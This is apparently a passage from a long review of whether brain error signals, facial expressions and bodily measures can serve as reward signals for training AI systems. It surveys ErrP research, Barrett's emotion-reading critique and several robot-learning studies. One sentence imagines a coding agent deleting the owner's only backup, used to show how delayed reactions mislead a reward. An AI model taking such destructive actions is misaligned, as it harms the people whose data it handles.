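Researchers work hard to keep participants' attention in the laboratory, but an assistant's user may be looking away when the assistant makes a mistake. Wessel and colleagues asked participants to report a downward-pointing triangle that appeared only three times in the session. Stewardson and Sambrook quizzed participants about the symbol after 5% of trials and fined them ten pence for a wrong answer.

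The event also needs a clear starting point, because researchers and decoders measure the wave from that point. An essay that gradually loses its argument over three paragraphs doesn't have one, unlike a robot's wrong turn. *The neural correlates of continuous feedback processing* recorded 20 people as an animated bar moved towards and past their guess. The reward-related signal was slow and centred on the back half of the head, and it began at least four seconds before the point of greatest reward. At its strongest, the moment-by-moment correlation between voltage and reward was only −0.14. A decoder built to find a brief frontal wave would probably miss a response like this.

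Delay is another obstacle. According to Stewardson and Sambrook, a 2012 experiment found that a gap between action and outcome largely eliminates the FRN, and the effects of bad pension advice, for example, may take twenty years to appear. *Human striatum is differentially activated by delayed, omitted, and immediate registering feedback* cites evidence that the medial prefrontal cortex also responds when an outcome arrives at an unexpected time, so a correct answer that loads slowly might still provoke a response. The same paper describes an experiment in which neutral feedback produced as large an FRN as negative feedback when people expected something positive.

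Observers also have to know what the agent was supposed to do. In one experiment that the ErrP review describes, people pressed a key to indicate a direction, and a robot turned its head either that way or another, so they knew the correct movement before the robot moved. But someone who asks an AI system for a proof usually doesn't know what the next line should be.

The FRN also depends on what people think the task is about. In a 2020 experiment that Stewardson and Sambrook discuss, the FRN reversed when researchers told people who were losing money to concentrate on predicting outcomes accurately, and returned to its usual direction when they told people to concentrate on reward. Two evaluators who understand their task differently could therefore produce opposite signals for the same event.

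Finally, the observer has to notice the mistake. If a coding agent deletes the only backup on Friday and the owner finds out on Monday, any ErrP will occur on Monday. A system that ties the signal to the latest event might penalise whatever the agent was doing then, perhaps telling the owner about the deletion. People can also react to mistakes that never happened. Wessel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which false feedback about correct responses engaged the brain's error-monitoring system. A reader who thinks a correct answer is wrong could likewise produce an ErrP.

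### One event, one person

According to the ErrP review, decoders can reliably detect ErrPs on single trials, which a system that learns from an observer must do. Single-trial detection is much harder than the smooth averages suggest. If bad outcomes lower the voltage by 2.27 microvolts and the background varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts (an invented figure), the best cut-off at one electrode and one moment would correctly sort 55% of single trials and 79% of 50-trial averages. Real decoders do better than 55% on single trials by combining many electrodes and moments.

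Eye movements make a decoder's accuracy harder to interpret. The front of the eye is electrically positive relative to the back, so turning the eye changes the voltage across the scalp, especially near the face. People tend to look at a robot that does something odd, and a decoder could learn to detect that glance and score well without using any brain activity. The glance might be useful, but it would be evidence of where the person looked rather than what they thought.

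Laboratories therefore remove eye movements from the recordings or discard the trials that contain them. Stewardson and Sambrook excluded 8 of their 64 volunteers for excessive artefacts, and discarded about 27% of the remaining participants' trials for eye movements and other interference. A device in daily use would have to do the same or risk learning from the interference. If people move their eyes more after errors, discarding those moments would also remove many of the errors.

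People differ in what they expect as well as in their brain waves. Stewardson and Sambrook fitted a simple learning model to each participant's choices. After every outcome, the expected value V shifts by a fraction α of the prediction error:

V_new = V + α · δ

The median α was 0.50, but the middle half of participants ranged from 0.26 to 0.80. An event may therefore still surprise one person but be routine to another, even if both have seen the same history and have the same opinion of the event.

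### The ninth spilled coffee

The learning model also shows why a prediction error weakens with repetition, even if the observer becomes no happier with the robot. If an observer gives a new robot an even chance of success, V starts at 0.5. If the robot then fails every time and α is 0.50, the first failure produces a δ of −0.5, the second −0.25, the third −0.125 and the fourth about −0.06. At the fourth failure, δ would be −0.20 with α at 0.26 and −0.004 with α at 0.80.

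The model describes people making choices, so it shouldn't be expected to give exact figures for spectators, but the data support the general pattern. In the meta-analysis, the difference in signal between bad and good outcomes was about half as large for likely outcomes as for unlikely ones. Alexander and Brown note that fMRI responses to errors are also stronger when errors are rare. Fatigue and wandering attention could weaken the signal further, though a break might reverse their effects, unlike those of changed expectations.

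A fall in ErrPs is therefore ambiguous for a reward designer. The agent may have improved, or the observer may have got used to its faults. If failure becomes normal, a success may even produce a larger response than a failure.

Explaining the agent's behaviour in advance may help less than one would hope. Sambrook and Goslin describe an experiment in which researchers told some participants the odds of each choice being rewarded. These participants used the information in their choices, but their FRN adjusted no faster than in people who had to learn the odds from experience. Someone might therefore understand and approve of a robot's new route on the first day and still produce an ErrP for several days. The evidence is mixed, since other studies found that the FRN followed people's stated predictions rather than the history of outcomes.

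### What an ErrP licenses

At best, an ErrP shows that an event violated what the observer expected of a correct agent. Even this requires evidence that the observer was paying attention and that the decoder wasn't responding to eye movements, a delay or novelty alone.

In some settings, an error-related potential (ErrP) is nearly as good as a report of disapproval. When someone presses the left arrow and the cursor goes right, their command defines the correct movement, and they are unlikely to be pleased with a different one. In Cacioppo and Tassinary's terms, the ErrP could then be a marker of unwanted movements within that one task. The ErrP review covers many interfaces that rely on this kind of situation, and reward models built on ErrPs began there too.

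The link weakens as the agent becomes more capable than the person watching it. The chess player who was startled by a rook sacrifice had a definite but wrong idea of what a good program would do.

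## Emotion read from faces and bodies: Barrett's critique and the replies

A developer who wants to know whether an observer was pleased, rather than whether something looked wrong, could try emotion recognition software, which assigns an emotional state to a person based on their face, voice or physiology. A laptop camera is enough to collect the data. Emotions also seem closer to approval than workload or surprise, because people are often happy with good work and annoyed by bad work.

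The plan only works if a face reveals what a person feels. Psychologists have argued about that for more than fifty years.

### Basic emotion theory

From the 1960s onwards, the American psychologists Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard developed the view that people have a small set of emotions, which evolved to deal with recurring problems such as predators and spoiled food. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In their view, each emotion has its own brain mechanism, pattern of bodily changes and facial expression. An expression may be useful to the person making it, since wide eyes take in more of the surroundings and a wrinkled nose keeps out some of a bad smell. It may also help other people, as when one person's disgusted face stops another from eating the same food.

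Ekman and Friesen's Facial Action Coding System makes the predictions precise by numbering each facial movement. A happy face should combine raised cheeks (6) with raised lip corners (12), which psychologists call a Duchenne smile. An angry face should scowl, with a lowered brow (4), raised upper eyelids (5), tightened eyelids (7) and tightened lips (23).

Basic emotion theory allows for angry people who don't scowl. An employee may hide anger from a manager, and cultures have "display rules" about who may show which feelings to whom. Later versions of the theory treat the scowl as a prototype, so an angry face may lack one of its usual movements or add another. But they still predict that scowls are common enough in anger, and rare enough otherwise, for an observer to identify the emotion.

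Some impressive evidence suggests that people from different cultures share some facial expressions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that Ekman reported in 1972. Members of the Fore, a remote people of Papua New Guinea, listened to short stories and showed how their faces would look if they were the person in the story. Ekman then played videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students, who chose from six emotion words. The students picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. They did no better than chance on surprise and fear, but if expressions were purely local customs, they should have done no better than chance on any of the six.

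### The argument of 2019

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, wrote the 2019 review with Ralph Adolphs, Stacy Marsella, Aleix Martinez and Seth Pollak. It covers more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. The review criticises what the five call the common view, that a person's emotional state can be read from a set of facial movements. They say they are not judging Ekman's theory as a whole. They also list some of their own earlier experiments among those that assumed the common view.

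Their argument has four steps:

1. Concluding that someone is angry because they are scowling is a reverse inference. It requires P(anger | scowl), the probability of anger given a scowl.
2. That inference is justified only if the scowl meets four criteria: reliability, specificity, generalisability and validity.
3. The published evidence doesn't show that any of the six expressions meets them.
4. So nobody can confidently infer an emotion from facial movements alone, however good the software that detects the movements.

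Most of the dispute is about the second and third steps. The table applies the criteria to scowling, with the review's findings on spontaneous expressions in adults:

| Criterion | What it requires | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | People usually scowl when they are angry | Weak |
| Specificity | People rarely scowl when they are not angry | Unknown, since few studies report it |
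| Generalisability | Both results hold in other settings and cultures | No measurements from small, remote societies |
| Validity | Independent evidence confirms that the person is angry | Almost never tested |

Barrett and her coauthors count reliability and specificity rates of 70–90% as strong evidence, 40–69% as moderate and 20–39% as weak. They rely on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the predicted expression in 22% of emotional events on average, with averages from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion.

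Published estimates of how often people scowl when angry differ a little. Barrett gave about 25% in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019). Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30%, and Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives about 35%, counting faces that made only some of the movements. All three figures are in the weak band and imply that people do not scowl during most episodes of anger.

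Barrett and colleagues could not calculate a comparable overall figure for how often people scowl when they are not angry, because most experimenters do not report how often an expression appeared without its emotion. People do scowl for other reasons. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI* gives the example of someone who has forgotten their reading glasses and is trying to read a menu.

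The missing number matters more than the one that newspapers quote. Suppose people scowl 30% of the time when angry. By the convention that Poldrack's example used, a scowl would be strong evidence of anger if people scowled less than 3% of the rest of the time, because 0.30 / 0.03 = 10. If they scowled more than 10% of the rest of the time, it would be weak evidence. And if a person were angry 5% of the time and scowled 10% of the rest, only about one scowl in seven would come from anger:

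0.30 × 0.05 / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

The probability that an angry person is scowling is easy to confuse with the probability that a scowling person is angry. A diagram in the review itself defines "positive predictive value" as the first of these, but the term means the second.

### Finding out who is really angry

Validity is hard to establish because a researcher testing whether scowls reveal anger must first know who is angry. Barrett and colleagues say that no objective measure of the body or brain can determine this. Researchers therefore ask participants or onlookers, or assume that a particular event makes people angry.

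The third method has misled people before. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave seven-month-old babies a biscuit and then took it away. The babies seemed to scowl, and the researchers concluded that babies of that age can express anger. Years later, members of the same team decided that these facial movements accompanied distress in general.

Researchers most often assess what participants feel by asking them. The best available evidence that a smile means happiness is therefore that smiling people say they are happy. If those reports are too unreliable for training AI, they are also a poor basis for validating smiles as a measure of happiness.

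The cross-cultural evidence is also limited, because nobody has systematically measured spontaneous expressions in small, remote societies. Researchers have mostly asked people there to interpret photographs. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies with the Hadza of northern Tanzania, which found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces. When Hadza participants heard a story and had to choose the matching face, they did better than chance only if the alternatives differed in how pleasant they looked. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, although it is supposed to express fear.

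The early studies in Papua New Guinea produced much stronger agreement, and Barrett and colleagues attribute part of that to the method. A participant who has to match a scowl to one of six emotion words can't answer "confused". When other researchers offered different stories, people readily matched the scowl to being determined or puzzled. These studies all test how people interpret faces, so they cast doubt on whether everyone reads the gasping face as fear, but they don't show whether Trobriand Islanders gasp when they are frightened.

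### Measuring faces and feelings together

A more direct test is to bring about an emotion and record the face. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined such experiments in three meta-analyses. The average effect size for co-occurrence was 0.13 when they required the full expression and 0.23 when they also counted partial expressions. The third analysis correlated how strongly people said they felt an emotion with how strongly they showed the predicted expression, and the average correlation was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

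Social interaction sometimes predicts facial expressions better than emotion does. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second produced a Duchenne smile. Interacting with the audience predicted smiling better than self-reported happiness did, and in the first study all eight smiles occurred during a social interaction.

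People make the textbook faces much more often when an experimenter asks them to pose, possibly because they know what those faces look like. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, participants showed the intended emotions clearly when they posed from photographs, but when they posed from written scenarios, they showed only happiness and surprise clearly.

Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, wanted poses from people who are good at portraying emotion. They used 604 photographs from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who had given well-known actors detailed situations to play, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. A group of 839 volunteers rated how strongly each scenario would evoke 13 emotions,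 without seeing the photographs. Three experts coded the movements in each face.

To compare two faces, the researchers used a match score:

m = 2 × (movements the faces share) / (total movements in both faces)

If one face has four movements, another has six, and they share two, then m = 4/10 = 0.4, which counts as moderate. The researchers assigned every scenario to one of the 13 emotions and compared each actor's face with the expression predicted for that emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise reached moderate reliability and specificity. Anger did not, although 128 of the scenarios were about it.

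The researchers also used software to group the scenarios by their ratings, without specifying which emotions to look for, and kept the grouping of 80 that made the faces within each group most alike. The faces matched at least moderately in 34 groups, but only one of these resembled the predicted face for a single basic emotion, fear. A group of smiling faces came from scenarios about happiness, interest, pride and surprise. Ten of the twelve most consistent groups contained only two to four photographs, and a few faces can easily match by chance, so these groups are less informative than they look.

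Two more groups of volunteers rated the photographs, either alone or with the scenarios. According to Northeastern University, ratings of a face alone did not reliably match ratings of the same face with its scenario, and people took most of the emotional meaning from the scenario. Barrett has long made the same point with a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams. Williams's face is easy to misread when it is cropped from the background. *Context Reconsidered* explains that the full picture shows Williams triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

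The actors were performing emotions, and a good actor may avoid a scowl because it is too obvious. The photographs are therefore better evidence of how people portray emotions than of what faces do when people feel them. Durán and Fernández-Dols's results don't have this weakness.

### Heartbeat, sweat and the brain

The rest of the body might indicate emotion more reliably than the face. Basic emotion theory predicts that each emotion has its own pattern of activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and other organs that people do not control voluntarily. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls this the fingerprints hypothesis. The comparison allows for some variation within each emotion, since real fingerprints vary with sweat and pressure but stay distinctive enough to identify someone.

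*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis that Barrett co-wrote, tested whether each emotion has its own pattern of bodily changes. Barrett and colleagues called it the most comprehensive to date, and reported that the meta-analyses had found no reliable relationship between any emotion and a specific set of bodily changes. When people are angry, for example, their skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in other emotions.

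Kreibig's earlier review of 134 studies, cited in *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, is more encouraging. In a majority of experiments, anger changed several measures in the same direction, for instance raising heart rate and lowering its variability. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kreibig's result is about reliability. A developer would also need specificity, and heart rate also rises in frightened people.

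Broad features of emotion may be easier to detect than specific emotions. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, heart rate and facial muscle activity vary mainly with how pleasant an emotion is, while skin conductance and pupil size vary more with how intense it is. A reward model might not need to separate anger from sadness if it could separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. This would not solve the case of the patient who learned about the tumour, because the correct answer was the unpleasant one.

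### Barrett's own theory is a separate matter

Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that the brain puts together each episode of anger to suit the situation, using past experience and concepts learned from the person's culture, and has no ready-made circuit for anger. One episode may help someone push past an obstacle and another may help them keep a rival at a distance, so the face and body do different things. On this view, the word "anger" covers a varied population of episodes with no common core.

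This explains why scowls would be unreliable, but the evidence that they are unreliable doesn't depend on it. Someone could believe that anger has its own circuit in the brain and also accept that people scowl in only 30% of angry episodes, perhaps because they learn to control their faces. Adolphs, who co-wrote the review, defines emotions by their function, such as escaping a predator, and leaves open how the brain and face carry it out. Even if emotions are constructed, a camera could detect anger quite well in a town where everyone has learned to scowl when angry.

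Brain imaging doesn't settle the question either. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes a meta-analysis in which every brain area that responded to one emotion also responded to at least one other. Barrett's group took this as support for the view that emotions are constructed. But two emotions could activate the same areas in different patterns, and later researchers have looked for such patterns.

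Appraisal theorists offer another account, set out in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019). They propose that people continually evaluate events, for example as new or as helpful to their goals, and that each evaluation moves a particular part of the face. If so, a lowered brow might be evidence of how a person evaluated something, which would be closer to approval than the label "angry" is. However, it might only mean that the person found a proof hard to follow.

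### The replies

Defenders of facial expressions as signs of emotion have often complained that Barrett attacks a position nobody holds. Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley and a leading proponent of the modern theory, had already written with Daniel Cordaro in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial movements and every experience of an emotion. If the theory predicts only a tendency, angry people who smile don't refute it.

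Barrett and colleagues quote that passage and agree that few scientists, if any, expect every angry face to look the same. But they reply that research practice doesn't yet reflect this. Experimenters still test one facial configuration per emotion, and review articles still print one photograph for each, which engineers then take literally. The review also sets its standard for strong evidence at 70% rather than 100%, and that standard comes partly from an article Keltner co-wrote.

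The defenders' objection to the 70% standard has some merit. As Le Mau and colleagues note, researchers introduced it for a different kind of experiment, in which viewers choose an emotion word for a photograph. A sign much less clearly has to appear in 70% of cases to be useful. For example, a rash that appears in a quarter of patients with a disease and almost nobody else is excellent evidence of the disease. Weak reliability shows that a camera would miss most anger, but how far to trust a positive reading depends largely on specificity, which most studies did not report. The 2019 review therefore shows that the common view lacks support on this question, but not that it is false.

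*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, a 2023 comment on Durán and Fernández-Dols, accepts their numbers but draws the opposite conclusion. It points out that the association between emotions and predicted facial signals is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects previously reported across personality and social psychology. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded studies that followed the same people through different emotions, and left studies of amusement out of their main analysis of happiness. It argues that including these studies would have made the association stronger.

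Both readings of the 0.30 correlation are defensible, because it is good evidence that feelings and faces are connected but accounts for only 9% of the variation. If smile strength and happiness both follow bell curves and are linearly related, a person whose smile is stronger than average will be happier than average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The objection about following the same people matters more for AI training, since a developer could calibrate the software to each user. The objection about amusement would help less, because although counting amusement as happiness may strengthen the link between smiling and happiness, people are often amused by things that go wrong.

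Keltner and the psychologist Alan Cowen reply more ambitiously that both sides spent too long on six emotions. In their semantic space theory, emotional experience has many dimensions that blend into one another, as colours do. If so, researchers should expect not to find six clear-cut expressions, and their failure to find them doesn't show that faces carry little information. Keltner, Cowen and colleagues made this case in a commentary published alongside the 2019 review. According to the Association for Psychological Science, such an approach would include responses like smiles of embarrassment and sympathetic vocal sounds.

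*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* tests the theory using 45,231 facial reactions, recorded mostly in North America, Europe and Japan as people watched 2,185 evocative videos. The viewers also reported what they felt. Their reports varied along 21 dimensions, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. Many movements differed in intensity between Japan and the other regions but were associated with similar feelings across regions.

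This is probably the best evidence for the defenders, because the researchers compared faces with what viewers reported feeling. The result makes it hard to argue that faces reveal only pleasantness. But software that predicts a dimension of emotion better than chance across tens of thousands of reactions can still be wrong about one person much of the time. The researchers also found "massive individual differences" in experience. And people probably show more on their faces when watching a video that researchers chose for its emotional power than when checking a spreadsheet.

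In 2021 Cowen, Keltner and colleagues published a study in which software labelled expressions in millions of videos. Particular expressions tended to appear in particular contexts, and the associations were similar in different parts of the world. This counts against the idea that expressions vary without any pattern. But nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt, so a smile at a wedding may have come from joy or from the photographer's request.

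The two sides have come closer than the tone of the argument suggests. Keltner and a co-author, replying to an earlier newspaper article by Barrett, objected that the dispute belonged in scientific journals, and much of it has since moved there. Both sides now regard six fixed facial expressions as inadequate and want larger studies of natural behaviour. Barrett and colleagues recommend following individuals through many situations while recording their face, posture, voice, physiology and surroundings. They think only such a rich set of measures is likely to identify emotions with high reliability and specificity. A webcam recording of a stranger provides very little of this data.

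### What emotion recognition software learns

Even if the defenders are right about what faces contain, software may not learn it. A developer usually starts with pictures or videos of faces and pays people to label them. A network then learns to predict the labels. The labellers weren't there and can't ask the person in the picture, so they write down what the face looks like to them. In symbols, the network learns

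P(label an onlooker would give | face)

while a developer who wants to know how users feel needs

P(what the person feels | face, situation)

Researchers disagree about whether onlookers can read feelings accurately from faces alone. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, observe that several recognition tools were built on the assumption that faces and feelings match, although this is still debated.

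*The Complex Emotion Expression Database* shows how such labels are produced. Eight trained actors posed emotions, and raters chose from four labels for each photograph. The database includes only photographs for which at least half the raters picked the intended label, so a photograph of an actor who was sad but looked thoughtful would have been excluded. This is a sensible way to collect clear examples for an experiment on perception, but a 95% score on these photographs would show only that software agrees with raters about faces they find easy to label.

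If thousands of labellers mistake concentration for anger, a network trained on their labels will make the same mistake, and training it on more photographs labelled this way will only make the mistake more consistent.

Software also has trouble detecting the facial movements themselves in ordinary pictures. Barrett and colleagues report that automatic coding agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing pictures. In a 2017 competition that used more ordinary pictures, accuracy fell below 83% and F1 below 0.65. Le Mau and colleagues tried using software to code the actors' photographs but abandoned it because their experts found that it systematically miscoded certain movements. Newer vision models have probably improved on this, but detecting a movement more accurately does not establish what the person feels. Barrett told Northeastern University that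 companies claiming to detect anger have, under the best conditions, algorithms that can "probably detect scowling".

Developers could instead train software on what people say they felt, as the study of 45,231 reactions did. That avoids relying on onlookers' judgments, but the software would reproduce any faults in the self-reports, as decoders trained on ratings do.

### Emotion from EEG

Researchers also decode emotions from brain waves, usually by showing people film clips or music videos meant to evoke particular feelings. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* describes a weakness in this approach. The experimenters choose the emotion categories in advance, select clips that separate them as well as possible, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If it succeeds, they may conclude they have found the brain's signature of each emotion. But this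 method can't reveal that the categories are wrong, because the classifier is given them from the start.

The datasets are small. Two of the most widely used, DEAP and SEED, contain recordings from 32 and 15 people, respectively. Researchers get more examples by cutting each recording into short segments, which can cause the same leakage between training and test data that inflated the workload results. White and Power demonstrated this leakage on recordings of emotional states.

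Facial muscle activity can also contaminate EEG recordings. *Investigating Patterns for Self-Induced Emotion Recognition from EEG Signals* found that a threshold on a single electrode above the left ear could distinguish joy from sadness, disgust, anger and fear. The useful signal was in the gamma band, while the delta, theta and alpha bands showed no significant differences. Muscles in the jaw and temple produce strong electrical activity at gamma frequencies, and electrodes near the ears pick it up. Some of the difference may therefore have come from people smiling or clenching their teeth, in which case a headset that relied on this signal would partly be detecting facial movement.

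### Smiling without approving

Even with an accurate reading of someone's emotion, we would still have to infer whether they approve. People smile for many reasons other than approval, yet smiles are the obvious candidate for a positive reward, and some products are already trained on facial expressions.

People sometimes smile out of politeness. In experiments that the psychologist Pamela Cole began in the 1980s, young children finished a task and received a beautifully wrapped reward, which turned out to be something like a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. While the adult who had given it to them smiled at them, they smiled and said thank you, but they also looked down, slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about the present. Measuring only their smiles would have wrongly suggested that they liked it. People may be less polite to a chatbot, but they often try new software while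 a colleague or its developer watches, so they may still smile out of politeness.

Embarrassment can also produce a smile. Published descriptions of the embarrassed face include raised lip corners, usually with the head turned down and away. A user might make that face when an assistant reads a private message aloud in a meeting.

Amusement at a failure is harder to separate from happiness. In one published set of prototypes that Barrett and colleagues reproduce, the amused face has all the facial movements of the happy one and adds only a backward tilt of the head. Suppose a household robot loads the cat's dinner into the dishwasher and its owner laughs. The owner really is amused, so the emotion reading would be correct, but the owner does not want the robot to do it again.

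Approval without a smile is probably even more common. Most of the judo winners didn't smile even at the moment of victory, and a person working alone has no audience to smile at. Someone who reads a difficult contract summary and finds it accurate may frown in concentration throughout. Training a system with smiles as the reward would count that summary as a failure.

Context would help with some of these cases. Software that had information about the cat's hunger might interpret the laugh correctly. But it would then be relying on its own inference about what the owner wanted, and the laugh would add little evidence.

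The 0.30 correlation gives a rough idea of how much signal is left after both steps. If felt happiness correlated with approval at 0.5, the invented figure from the earlier example, and smiles were linked to approval only through happiness, the correlation between smiling and approval would be 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. Smiles would account for about 2% of the variation in approval. A developer who calibrated the software to each user might do several times better, but would have to ask each user for their judgement to find out.

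## Reward models that have been built on these signals

Researchers have trained game-playing programs, robot arms and simulated cars on ErrPs, blood flow and facial expressions. They usually report that the system learned faster or succeeded more often. Whether such a result relates to approval depends on who wore the sensor and what they were reacting to. Often they were reacting to something other than the system the researchers trained.

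### Early experiments with ErrPs

*EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors* cites 2010 work by Iturrate and colleagues as evidence that spectators also produce ErrPs, so an observer's brain could supply a reward. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (Xu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first systems to use ErrPs as their only reward had few states and just two actions.

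In 2017, researchers in Bremen used ErrPs to teach a robot arm the meaning of three hand gestures. A person gestured, the arm moved left, right or forward, and software checked the next 0.7 seconds of EEG for an ErrP. If it found none, the learning algorithm received a reward of 1; otherwise it received 0. The detector was about 90% accurate, averaged over correct and wrong movements. In the simulated version of the task, the arm made fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first.

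The people in this experiment were reacting to the robot as it learned. As with a cursor that goes the wrong way, an ErrP was close to a complaint that the machine had not followed a command. However, with only three gestures and three movements, the arm could not do something unexpected but better.

Xu and colleagues wanted to train programs on harder tasks with fewer reactions. Five people watched a program play three simple grid games, making one move every 1.5 seconds. In the maze game, the program had to reach a marked square. The researchers first had people watch every step of the program's training, and deducted reward whenever they detected an ErrP. This took about 2,000 reactions per person. They then tried showing people only 20 games, which a search program had generated in advance. From the ErrPs they estimated which moves the person considered correct, and turned the estimate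 into an extra reward, rₐ. The program trained on

r = rₑ + 3e^(−k/80) · rₐ

where rₑ is the game's own reward for winning and k counts the games played in training. The weight on the ErrP term starts at 3, falls to about 1.1 after 80 games, and is only 0.15 after 240. With this method, the program learned 2.25 times as fast as it did without ErrPs, and needed about 76% fewer reactions than when people watched every step.

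The fading weight is a sensible way to use a noisy signal. ErrPs help the program find the target early on, when it would otherwise wander, but winning determines what it finally learns. The experiment is good evidence that ErrPs can speed up training towards a goal someone has already written down, but it doesn't test whether the signals could supply the goal.

Xu and colleagues also argue that ErrPs are more accurate than asking people. They had online workers press one key for a correct maze move and another for a wrong one. With 1.5 seconds per move, the workers correctly labelled 53% of wrong moves and 74% of correct ones, even after the researchers excluded anyone who responded to less than half the moves. In recordings from 12 people, the ErrP decoder averaged 73% on wrong moves and 70% on correct ones. The decoder was clearly better at catching errors, but the study compared online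 workers in a hurry with volunteers in a laboratory. Most of the workers said they would need 1.5 to 3 seconds or longer to label every move correctly, so a fairer test of asking people would let them pause the game.

The decoder also detected some mistakes more reliably than others, averaging 77% when the program moved to a wrong square and 72% when it wrongly stayed where it was. Nine of the ten best-detected mistakes were wrong moves. The difference is small, but a reward based on these ErrPs would penalise wrong actions slightly more consistently than failures to act.

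### Two studies from Korea University

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (July 2025) moved from grid games to a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a red can and put it in a marked place without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. A decoder estimated p, the probability that a two-second segment of EEG contained an ErrP, and the arm received

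r = 1 − p

so a segment that the decoder was 90% sure contained an ErrP earned 0.1. The researchers gave this term a weight and combined it with a reward for completing the task and a penalty for collisions.

They compared the result with two other arms. One received only the reward for success and the penalty for collisions, which researchers call a sparse reward because most movements earn nothing. The other had a dense reward, written by hand, that also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

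| Stage of training | Sparse reward | With ErrP reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.12 | 0.06 ± 0.18 |
| Middle | 0.01 ± 0.05 | 0.17 ± 0.30 | 0.25 ± 0.41 |
| Late | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.39 ± 0.39 | 0.54 ± 0.45 |

The arm with the sparse reward essentially never learned the task in the time available. The arm with the ErrP reward succeeded in 39% of attempts late in training, a large improvement but below the 54% achieved with the dense reward.

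In November, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, reported a similar experiment with longer training. They used the formula

r_total = r_env + α · (0.5 − p)

where r_env is the sparse reward and α sets the weight of the ErrP term. A probability of 0.5 now changes nothing. With α at 0.3, a probability of 0.9 costs the arm 0.12, and a probability of 0.1 earns it 0.12. Kim and colleagues varied α to see how much influence the ErrP term should have:

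| Weight α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No ErrP term | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

The arm succeeded most often when the ErrP term had a weight of 0.3. At 0.5 it succeeded less often than with no ErrP term, but had the fewest collisions. Kim and colleagues think the high weight amplified noise in the ErrP signal and pushed the arm towards "overly cautious motion planning". They suggest that such caution might be useful where mistakes are dangerous. But an arm that seldom reaches the can has fewer chances to knock over the cereal box, so the low number of collisions may be weak evidence that it moves safely.

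The spreads are very wide, with 0.45 for the average of 0.37. If that is a standard deviation, most runs must have learned the task almost completely or hardly at all, since the standard deviation would be √(0.37 × 0.63) ≈ 0.48 if every run ended with an arm that either always succeeded or always failed. Kim and colleagues ran the experiment five times for each of 12 decoders at a weight of 0.3, but don't state how many runs they used to compare weights. If each figure came from five runs, the rise from 0.22 to 0.37 would have a standard error of about 0.26 and be indistinguishable from chance. With sixty runs each, the standard error would be 0.08 and the rise would be more convincing.

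The collision figures are even less certain, since their spreads are up to eight times their averages. Average collisions were higher at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 than with no ErrP term, although Kim and colleagues conclude that small and moderate weights reduced collisions.

The best weight also changed between the two studies. In July the researchers tried 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and got the best results at 0.7, whereas in November a weight of 0.5 was already harmful. The difference between the formulas doesn't easily explain this, because 1 − p and 0.5 − p differ only by a constant, which doesn't change the best behaviour if every attempt lasts equally long. A designer would probably have to find the right weight again for each new task. Kim and colleagues could do so because they had an independent measure of success, which was whether the can reached its place. A designer who uses brain signals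 because nobody can define success would have no such measure and would have to ask people.

### Recordings of a different robot

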